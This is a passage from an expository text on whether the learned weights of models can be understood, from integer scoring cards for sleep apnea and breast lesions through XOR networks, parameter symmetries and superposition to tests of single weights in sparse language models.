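With 33 features, at most five of them in use, and a bias between −100 and 100, there are about 150 trillion possible cards before the doctors' other requirements rule any out. Ustun and Rudin ran an integer-programming solver for an hour to search them. The solver divides the cards into groups, calculates a limit on how good any card in a group could be, and discards the group if it has already found a better card elsewhere, so it doesn't have to test every card.

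They then compared SLIM with methods that allow decimal weights. The percentages come from patients whose records the training had not used:

| Method | Features in the final model | Apnea cases detected | False alarms among patients without apnea |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Ridge | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 31 | 62.7% | 19.8% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |

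Ridge, with six times as many features, would detect about 46 more cases than SLIM in every 1,000 patients with apnea. This is a modest loss for a card that fits on a slip of paper, though it may matter to those 46 patients. The method in the last row met all the doctors' requirements but missed most cases. It needed at least eight features to detect as many as SLIM.

None of these models is a very good test. The card is right for about two patients in three. Telling every patient that they had apnea would be right more often, because about 77 per cent of the patients in the records had it. But this would give a false alarm to every patient without apnea, which is why the doctors set a limit on false alarms.

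SLIM can also learn M-of-N rules directly, whereas Towell and Shavlik extracted them from a trained network. If every weight must be 0 or 1, training determines which conditions to count and the bias sets M. On a set of breast tumours, this produced a five-of-eight rule with an error rate of 4.8 per cent on new cases, compared with 3.4 per cent for both ordinary SLIM and ridge.

### Cards that estimate risk

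Many medical cards give a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) adapted their method to produce such cards and called it RiskSLIM. It converts a total s, including the bias, into a risk of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a total of 2 means a risk of 88 per cent. RiskSLIM replaces the share of misclassified examples with a penalty that depends on the probability the card gave to the actual outcome. For a patient with a total of 2, the penalty is 0.13 if the patient turns out to be ill and 2.13 if not. RiskSLIM looks for the small whole-number weights that minimise the average of these penalties plus a further penalty for each feature used.

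RiskSLIM can also prove that no better card exists. The average penalty is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so a flat plane that touches its surface at one point lies below it everywhere else. Each plane gives a lower limit on the penalty, and many planes together give a tighter one. The search ends when the lowest value the planes allow equals the value of the best card found so far. If that card still performs badly, the doctors know that their requirements are too strict and that a longer search would not help.

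The proof can take a long time. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) found in *FasterRisk* that, with a limit of 15 minutes, RiskSLIM could not finish any card with more than one feature on a set of credit data. Training decimal weights and rounding them is faster, but it can erase much of the difference between them. In their example, the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Doubling them first preserves more of the differences, giving 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, but nobody knows in advance which multiplier is best.

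FasterRisk tries many multipliers. It works in three steps:

1. Find good decimal weights for a small number of features, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each stage.
2. Swap single features for others, and keep every version whose penalty stays within a set tolerance of the best.
3. Multiply each version's weights by about 20 different numbers, and round them one at a time, choosing each step to keep the penalty low.

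This takes minutes, and in the published comparisons the cards ranked patients at least as well as RiskSLIM's. The method no longer provides a proof that no better card exists, but it does guarantee a limit on how much rounding can reduce accuracy.

FasterRisk returns a whole pool of cards, which shows how much choice the data leave. Liu and colleagues print two cards for judging from a mammogram whether a breast lesion is malignant:

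| Feature | First card | Second card |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply outlined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Age 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Age 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

Given a malignant and a benign case picked at random from new data, the first card scores the malignant one higher about 85 per cent of the time, and the second about 86 per cent (counting ties as half). But the two cards can give the same patient different risks. A 50-year-old with an oval lesion whose margin is neither circumscribed nor spiculated scores −2 on the first card, a risk of 22.8 per cent, and 1 on the second, a risk of 34.6 per cent. Both cards are easy to read, but they give different reasons for her result. Liu and colleagues present the pool as an advantage, because doctors can choose the card that best fits what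 they know.

Newer methods change what the search optimises or what it may choose. *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) fits the points and the cut-offs between categories such as low, medium and high risk at the same time. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, optimise the net benefit of acting on the card, weighing the cases it catches against its false alarms. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), language models propose the conditions and each condition counts for one point, much like the equal weights that Dawes defended.

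### Rudin's case and Lipton's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of SLIM, RiskSLIM and FasterRisk, made the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Organisations often use a model that nobody can follow and add a second, simpler model to explain its decisions. Rudin argued that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. A defendant or patient has no way to tell whether the explanation they receive is wrong. She also denied that complicated models are generally more accurate when the inputs are already meaningful, such as criminal records and test results.

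The apnea results partly support Rudin, since the card came close to models with six times as many features but did not equal the best of them. Her argument about explanations does not require the card to perform equally well, however. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more missed cases to get a test whose every result its doctors can check.

Liu and colleagues add that people can see what would change their result and can more easily spot errors in the data. Suppose the apnea card flags a man of 45 whose only points are 4 for hypertension. He can see that the result depends entirely on his blood pressure record, and if that record belongs to someone else, he can have it corrected.

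In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton disputed the common belief that linear models are easier to understand than deep neural networks. He distinguished several meanings of "transparent". One is that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A weighted sum of thousands of inputs fails this test, and so does a large network. Another is that each input and weight makes sense by itself. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, and a weight on an obscure combination of measurements explains little. A network may instead start from inputs that people recognise, such as words or pixels.

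Lipton's objection applies to the 8 detector, which is linear but has 324 weights, but not to a five-line card. Rudin does not recommend linear models of every size. Lipton and Rudin differ more over how often a short card is enough. On a set of spam emails, the most accurate SLIM model used 34 of the 57 available features. It made fewer errors than ridge, but few people could memorise 34 rows or keep track of how they combine.

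### Apartment prices with visible and hidden weights

Rudin and Lipton both make claims about what people can understand, which experiments can test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 paid online participants in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half the participants could see the model's weights. The two-feature model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for all ordinary apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

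In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even the groups that saw no weights. This fits Lipton's argument, and it happened with only eight features. The weight for the total number of rooms may have been particularly confusing. It was negative because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately.

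Understanding the model better did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than those with the hidden eight-feature one, although copying the model would have made participants more accurate on average.

The last apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights corrected this less than those who could not. The later experiments varied the conditions:

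| Experiment | Participants | Design | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to typical US levels | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse with visible weights if there was no warning, no significant difference if there was |

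Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since pointing out the oddity removed the disadvantage. They suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, and having people make their own estimate first.

The second and fourth experiments replicated the main finding, but the same team ran all four, with one kind of model and one task. The participants were not estate agents, and their answers did not affect anyone's housing. People shown the two-feature model could also see six facts about each apartment that the model did not use, which may have made it look too simple to trust. Doctors who use the same card every day might do better than these participants.

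The researchers could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they built the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. Readable weights helped them look for a flaw in advance, but did not help people who were judging one apartment after another. Rudin's argument relies mostly on the first kind of use, in which a doctor, regulator or patient has a reason to check the model. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against her argument than against the hope that people will catch a model's mistakes simply because its weights are on the screen.

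### What people supply and what training supplies

Everything a doctor would call a concept on the apnea card existed before training. People had already defined hypertension, for example, measured it and recorded it as a yes or no. Training selected five of the 33 features and set the points. A defender of Mitchell could therefore say that the card's concepts are in its row labels and not in its weights. The number 4 appears on the card for both age and hypertension, and a reader needs the label beside it to know what it refers to.

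As with the two-of-three perceptron, though, people can read the card as a whole even if they can't read its numbers individually. Programs that people write also depend on labels. Without them, the 2 in the last line of the referee program would be just as obscure.

Some methods leave a little of the labelling to training. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the cut-offs for continuous measurements along with the points. Such a method could set an age cut-off at 57 instead of 60 if that worked better, but someone still has to give it the patients' ages.

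Limiting the features and weights would help much less with the 8 detector. SLIM could restrict it to five pixels with whole-number points, and a row such as "if the pixel in row 7, column 9 is dark, add 3" would be easy to apply. But the row would not explain why the image is an 8, and five pixels are unlikely to be enough to recognise many 8s. A useful card for 8s would need inputs such as "has a closed loop in the upper half", and working those out from the pixels is most of the task of recognising an 8.

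## What hidden layers and scale add to the difficulty

A network with hidden layers learns intermediate properties of its inputs, so nobody has to supply a property such as "has a closed loop in the upper half". A hidden unit sits between the input and the output, and training rather than a designer determines its role. It computes a weighted sum, as a perceptron does, then passes the result to other units. The Mark I's association units also sat between input and output, but their wiring was fixed and documented. When training sets the weights on both sides of a unit, the weights are the only record of what the unit responds to.

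### Weights between two unnamed units

In a single perceptron, each weight applies to a named input, such as a referee, a pixel or a blood marker. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) explains that a network without hidden units has no internal representation, so it must rely on the coding its inputs arrive with. This limits what the network can compute, but it also lets a reader see which named input each weight applies to.

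Suppose Mitchell's 8 detector gets ten hidden layers of 100 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Then 32,400 weights connect pixels to the first layer, 90,000 connect one hidden unit to another, and 100 connect the last layer to the output. A weight of 0.7 from unit 12 in layer 3 to unit 58 in layer 4 explains little until we know what both units do. What unit 12 responds to depends on its incoming weights, and what unit 58 contributes to the answer depends on its outgoing ones. Nearly three-quarters of the weights in this network therefore need an interpretation at both ends before they have even the limited meaning of a referee's weight.

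Training gives no hints about these roles. Rosenblatt's rule needs a target for each unit, and hidden units have none. The usual solution is back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. It calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the final error and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The book chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives the formulas for units whose output a rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The error share δ of a hidden unit h is

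δₕ = aₕ(1 − aₕ) × [the sum, over every unit k that h feeds, of δₖ × the weight from h to k],

and the weight from input i to h changes by a small constant times δₕ times the value of input i. The incoming weights of a hidden unit therefore change according to its outgoing weights, which usually start at random values. At no point does anyone specify what the unit should detect.

### Two networks for the same function

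Suppose an editor calls in a third referee whenever exactly one of the first two approves a paper. No single perceptron can compute this function, called "exclusive or" (XOR). When neither referee approves, the output must be 0, so b cannot be positive. When one approves, the output must be 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both referees approve.

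Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, solve the problem, and they can do it in different ways:

| Unit | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ is 1 if | x₁ + x₂ > 0 (at least one approves) | x₁ − x₂ > 0 (only the first approves) |
| h₂ is 1 if | −x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 > 0 (they do not both approve) | −x₁ + x₂ > 0 (only the second approves) |
| Output is 1 if | h₁ + h₂ − 1 > 0 (both hidden units are on) | h₁ + h₂ > 0 (at least one hidden unit is on) |

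These are the values of h₁, h₂ and the output for every case:

| Who approves | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| First only | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Second only | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Both | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Both networks are correct, but they follow different rules. The first combines OR with NOT-AND, checking that at least one referee approves, but not both. The second joins two separate cases, "first only" and "second only". Only the second network's output unit receives information about which referee approved alone, because the first network's hidden units have the same values in either case.

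Many of the weights are the same in both networks. The first referee's input has a weight of 1 to h₁ and −1 to h₂, and both hidden units have a weight of 1 to the output. But in one network the weight from h₁ to the output applies to "at least one approves", and in the other it applies to "only the first approves".

The two networks can give different outputs when h₂ fails or the referees approve only partially. If h₂ is stuck at 0, the first network never outputs 1, while the second still does when only the first referee approves. Setting a component to zero to see how the output changes is a standard test called ablation. If both referees give 0.4, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A single perceptron can also have many sets of weights for one rule, but these two networks follow different rules, and it is impossible to tell from records of ordinary yes/no decisions which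 rule is in use.

### Reordering, flipping and rescaling

Networks with different weights can follow the same rules. *Multilayer Perceptrons* presents a network for XOR whose output unit subtracts AND from OR. The first network above turns into this one if h₂ fires when both referees approve instead of when at least one does not. Its incoming weights change from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) and its bias from 1.5 to −1.5. To compensate, its weight to the output changes from 1 to −1, and the output's bias rises from −1 to 0. The chapter rightly calls the meanings of the two hidden units easy to understand, although one of its sentences mistakenly swaps them and has the output subtract OR from AND.

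Changes like this, which alter the weights but leave the output the same for every input, are called symmetries. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey them in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The simplest is reordering the units in a hidden layer. Swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged, because each unit in the next layer sums the contributions it receives, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷.

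Flipping the signs of a hidden unit's weights and bias leaves the network's output exactly the same if the unit uses an odd activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). An activation function turns a unit's sum into its output, and if an odd one gives a for z, it gives −a for −z. Reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights and bias therefore reverses its output, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels the effect. With 100 such units, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of flips. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that even activation functions also produce a sign symmetry. They give the same output for z and −z, so flipping the signs of only the incoming weights and bias leaves the unit's output unchanged.

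Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 undoes this. For example, an incoming weight of 0.2 and an outgoing weight of 5 can become 2 and 0.5 without changing the network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general form, which holds for any positive factor. The size of a weight into a hidden unit therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the unit's scale, which is as arbitrary as the choice between pixel values of 0 to 1 and 0 to 255.

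*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) cites a 1993 result that, for typical weights in an ordinary layered network, reorderings and the changes that the activation function allows are the only changes that preserve the output everywhere. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, allow more. In attention, the part that lets a model draw on earlier words, the weights that form "queries" and those that form "keys" affect the result only through the product of two matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12. One can mix the columns of the first matrix in any reversible way if the second undoes the mixing, so a single number in either matrix can take almost any value without changing the output.

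These symmetries matter less for reading a network than their number suggests. If someone has found that unit 12 responds to loops, reordering the units changes only that unit's number. After a flip, the unit signals a loop with a low value instead of a high one. Renaming a variable or moving an independent line in a program is the same kind of change. A reader can also remove much of the freedom by convention, for instance by giving every ReLU incoming weights of the same total length. According to *Interfaces and Modules*, methods for merging trained networks exploit the reorderings. They have to match up the units before comparing the weights.

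No combination of these changes converts one of the two XOR networks above into the other. Each hidden unit's weights on the two referees have the same sign in the first network and opposite signs in the second. Reordering the units, flipping a whole unit or rescaling it by a positive factor does not change whether those signs match. The two networks would therefore still need different explanations after a reader had removed every symmetry.

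### Concepts spread over several units

Each hidden unit in the examples so far has had its own description. In a distributed representation, one concept is spread over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. *Multilayer Perceptrons* describes a model of English verbs that codes syllables this way. The model has 14 units for possible syllable beginnings, 6 for vowels and 18 for endings. The word "bid" switches on three units, one each for b, i and d. The 38 units can represent 14 × 6 × 18 = 1,512 combinations, which would otherwise need one unit each.

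Every unit in that code is easy to read because a person designed it. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used training to find the code instead. His network answered questions about two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same structure and 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it output the person or people who stood in that relationship. Each of the 24 people had their own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that two people were related or even shared a nationality. The person units all fed into a layer of six hidden units, and the relationship units fed into another six. A central layer combined the two codes, and a further hidden layer led to the output.

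After training on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, the network could answer questions it had not seen. A note in Fermat's Library's annotated copy of *Learning distributed representations of concepts* explains that memorising pairs would have failed because the person in each test question had appeared during training only with other people, never with the correct answer. The network needed to represent what the people had in common.

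Of the six hidden units for people, one separated the English from the Italians, another reflected a person's generation, and a third reflected the branch of the family. These features make sense for the task because the answer always has the same nationality as the person in the question, and a relationship such as "aunt" moves up one generation. The network represented Colin by a pattern across the six units, and each unit helped to represent all 24 people.

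Reading the weights works here, but a reader has to look at them in groups. A reader learns little from the weight from Colin to the nationality unit alone. Listing all 24 of the unit's incoming weights beside the names shows its role, because the weights separate the English people from the Italians. This method depends on the names, and the weights from the six-unit code to the central layer have no names at either end, so a reader has to interpret the code first. In another text, Hinton (1986) called distributed representations "harder to think about than local representations", in which each concept has its own unit.

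### Three features in two dimensions

A distributed representation does not have to lose information. Two features spread over two units can still point in perpendicular directions, and a reader who finds those directions can separate the features perfectly. Features are harder to separate in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

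Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* with three colours and two units. The colours are directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The overlap between two directions is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates. For red and green, it is 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2, and the other two pairs give the same result. To store several colours, the network adds their directions. To read one back, it takes the overlap of the stored point with that colour's direction and applies a ReLU, which turns negative results into 0:

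| Colours present | Stored point | Red, green, blue before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one primary colour is present, the network reconstructs it perfectly. When two are present, it identifies the right ones but at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so white becomes identical to black. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a point in the plane always determines the colour if at most two of the three primaries are present. Without that limit, different colours can share a point, as do a dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3).

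The first unit rises with red and falls with green or blue, and the second rises with green and falls with blue, so neither stands for a single colour. A later unit that detects green needs the weights (−1/2, √3/2), and one that detects blue needs (−1/2, −√3/2). Both have a weight of −1/2 on the first unit, so that weight alone does not show which colour the later unit detects. Rotating the axes would not help, because a plane cannot contain three mutually perpendicular directions.

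Real networks have far more dimensions, which makes superposition much more efficient. According to a formula that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use, the largest overlap between any two of n features in d dimensions is at least the square root of (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). This minimum is 1/2 for three features in a plane, but only 0.03 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. If an arrangement reached this minimum and 17 features were on at full strength, the reading for an absent feature would be at most 17 × 0.03 = 0.51, and the reading for a present one would be at least 1 − 16 × 0.03 = 0.52. A cut-off between these values would identify all 17 correctly, even with ten times as many features as dimensions.

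### When networks use superposition

That superposition is possible does not mean that training produces it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained small networks to squeeze artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. Some features were more important than others, in that errors on them counted for more. In one experiment, five features had to pass through two dimensions, and the results depended on how often the features were zero:

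| How often each feature is zero | What the trained network represented |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, in perpendicular directions |
| 80 per cent of the time | Four features, in two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90 per cent of the time | All five, in the shape of a pentagon |

Superposition is more useful when features are rare because they seldom interfere with each other. If each of five independent features is present 20 per cent of the time, two or more appear together in about 26 per cent of cases. At 10 per cent, this falls to about 8 per cent. When only one feature is present, a ReLU alone removes any negative overlap. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, and removing it also requires a negative bias. Elhage and colleagues found no superposition in the same networks without a ReLU, which represented only the most important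 features.

As far as Elhage and colleagues knew, the experiments were the first to clearly demonstrate superposition in trained networks. They gave no evidence that language models work this way, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The researchers also had no settled definition of a feature. One option was any property that people can understand, but this would exclude useful properties that nobody has understood yet. They mostly defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit of its own. In the toy networks, the experimenters had chosen the features themselves, but any claim that a real network has more features than dimensions depends on how a feature is defined.

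The theory does fit what researchers see when they examine individual units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most units in transformers respond to many seemingly unrelated inputs, although units with a single meaning can exist in the same layer. The toy networks also produced both kinds of unit.

### Weights that reflect only overlap

If features overlap, the connections between them do too. In the colour example, the network only has to copy each colour from input to output, so the ideal weights between features would be 1 from each colour to itself and 0 between different colours. Multiplying out the network's actual weights still gives 1 from each colour to itself, but gives −1/2 between different colours. The −1/2 is there only because three directions had to fit into a plane, but a reader might infer from it that the network had learned that red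 is evidence against green.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such numbers "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained two networks that differed only in their random seed, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other. The interference weights were also mostly small, so one could discard them by size. This no longer worked in a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, because the useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size.

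Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, with low confidence in all its claims. They also stressed that interference weights are real connections that affect the output whenever the features involved are active. These weights might help explain why tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool a network. An engineer looking for ways a network could fail should keep them, while someone trying to find out what it has learned would want to set them aside.

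A follow-up, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), found interference weights in a trained language model. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a single-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters (weights and other learned numbers). They rewrote it as direct connections between things that are easier to name, such as the pieces of words it reads, its features and the pieces it can predict next. Each pair has its own number in this version, for a total of about 331 million.

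For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a piece that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, though the harm is slight because other parts of the model usually outweigh it. Someone who read the weights in order of size would start with a useless connection.

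But large weights are not always misleading. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the pieces of Chinese characters and full stops expected to come next. Across the whole model, weights of every size included both helpful and harmful ones, so Turner and colleagues ranked weights by their average effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01, compared with an error of about 3.3 at the end of training. This still left roughly 100 million weights for a one-layer model. They suspect that choosing better features would simplify the model more than improving how weights are ranked.

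### From three weights to a trillion

The systems described so far differ enormously in size, and current language models are larger still. The French company Mistral (2026) gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, up from 675 billion for the previous version, Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, 2025).

| System | Learned numbers |
|---|---|
| Two-of-three perceptron | 3 weights and a bias |
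| XOR network with two hidden units | 6 weights and 3 biases |
| Mitchell's 8 detector | 324 weights and a threshold |
| Towell and Shavlik's promoter network | about 3,000 connections |
| Turner and colleagues' one-layer transformer | about 2.9 million |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion |

Reading the parameters of Mistral Large 4 at one per second would take about 33,000 years. The model uses only about 52 billion of them, or 5 per cent, at a time, because each piece of text passes through only some of its parts. Reading those would still take more than 1,600 years, and the selection can change with the next piece of text.

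The number of weights is the lesser part of the problem. A perceptron with a thousand weights can have a rule as short as "at least 500 of 1,000". An XOR network has only nine learned numbers, but its output weights can't be read without an account of its hidden units. Turner and colleagues made their model about a hundred times larger to make it easier to read, because each new number connected two things that a person could hope to name.

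A large program also has more lines than anyone will read, but a programmer can open one file and find out what a particular line does. A reader cannot look up a single weight from Mistral Large 4 in the same way, because the weight probably joins two unnamed units, each of which may take part in many features, and its value may partly reflect overlap between those features. Unlimited time would not solve these problems without a way to identify the features.

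Size still makes a whole network harder to understand. Every added layer puts more steps between a weight and the nearest named input or output, and a proposed explanation takes longer to check when there are more places where it could fail. A large network may also have learned a great deal. If it stores about as many separate facts as an encyclopedia, a complete description will be long even after someone has named every feature.

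## Testing single weights in language models

A researcher can set a weight to zero and see which of the network's predictions change, even when the weight joins two unnamed units. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) built on this idea to test whether one weight in a language model can have a short description that holds across the whole range of text the model learned from. Researchers more often choose a behaviour first, such as closing a quotation mark, and then look for the parts of the network responsible. That approach can miss what else a weight does on other text.

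### From a weight to a written condition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over all positions, of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. The test goes through these steps for each weight:

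1. Run the model twice on the same text, once intact and once with the weight set to zero.
2. Measure how much the two sets of probabilities differ at each position. Keep the most affected positions, enough to account for 90 per cent of the total difference.
3. Show these positions, with up to eight tokens on either side, to a second language model. It writes a short Python function that is true or false at any position in a text. Collect 100 such candidates.
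4. Run the first model with the weight present only where a candidate's condition holds, and again with the weight present only where it does not. Keep the candidate with the best score.
5. Score that candidate again on text that the second model never saw.

For one weight in a model of Python code, the winning condition was that the current token is "import" or "from", the words that begin a line that loads a library.

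The score depends on four losses: L(full) for the intact model, L(off) with the weight removed everywhere, L(in) with the weight present only where the condition holds, and L(out) with the weight present only where it fails. From these come two measures:

recovery = 1 − [L(in) − L(full)] / [L(off) − L(full)]

inverse = 1 − [L(out) − L(full)] / [L(off) − L(full)]

Suppose the intact model's loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3404. If restoring the weight only where the condition holds lowers the loss to 2.34004, recovery is 1 − 0.00004/0.0004 = 0.9. If restoring it only at the other positions gives a loss of 2.34034, the same calculation gives an inverse of 0.15. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.85. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its condition holds at no more than half of all positions.

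Without this coverage limit, a condition that is always true would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A condition that is true at random positions scores about the share of positions it covers, so under the limit its expected score is at most 0.5.

In the examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim print, the inverse adds little information beyond recovery. The two add up to roughly 1, as in 0.79 and 0.19 or 0.34 and 0.65, so 1 − inverse is nearly the same number as recovery. Excluding vague descriptions therefore depends mostly on the coverage limit, which is fairly loose. A condition that holds at half of all positions can pass if those positions account for three-quarters of the weight's effect.

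### Networks in which most weights are zero

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not expect much from testing single weights in these models, because superposition makes such weights hard to interpret. They mainly studied weight-sparse models, whose training forces nearly all weights to be exactly zero.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, developed this kind of training at OpenAI. The network starts dense. After every training step, the procedure zeroes all but the largest weights in each matrix, and the share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can come back if a later step makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Since each hidden unit has only a few connections, the network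 cannot easily spread one concept over many units. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the method's big advantage is that it very simply rules out interference weights, the connections that exist only because features overlap.

In a network of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights make the parts easier to trace but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, but requires more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered nonzero weights do not form. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, compared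 with about 60 trillion on everything else.

Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it, so they do not expect to train leading models this way. They also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for "double quote" to "single quote" and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They describe these results as preliminary.

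### How many weights pass

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four models. One was a weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on Python code, with about 99 per cent of its weights at zero. Two came from Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, who trained a sparse model, with about 98 per cent zeros, and a dense one on a collection of simple stories. The fourth was Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The test used a sample of nonzero weights from the layers of hidden units that alternate with attention in a transformer. These are the shares that passed:

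| Model | Same text as the condition came from | One new passage | Strict test on ten new passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

To pass the strict test, a weight must have an average score of at least 0.75 over ten new passages. That average must also be clearly higher than a weight with no valid description would get, given how much the score varies between passages.

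The paper's abstract puts the interpretable share of a sparse model's weights at 12 to 31 per cent, a range that matches none of the columns and lies between the last two. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates for one new passage, which are 17 to 35 per cent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for the dense ones. The strict rates are the most reliable, because many weights that pass on a single passage do so by luck, especially in dense models. After Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the variation due to the choice of passage, 85 to 90 per cent of the variation in scores between weights remained in the sparse models, but only 47 per cent remained in Pythia-70m.

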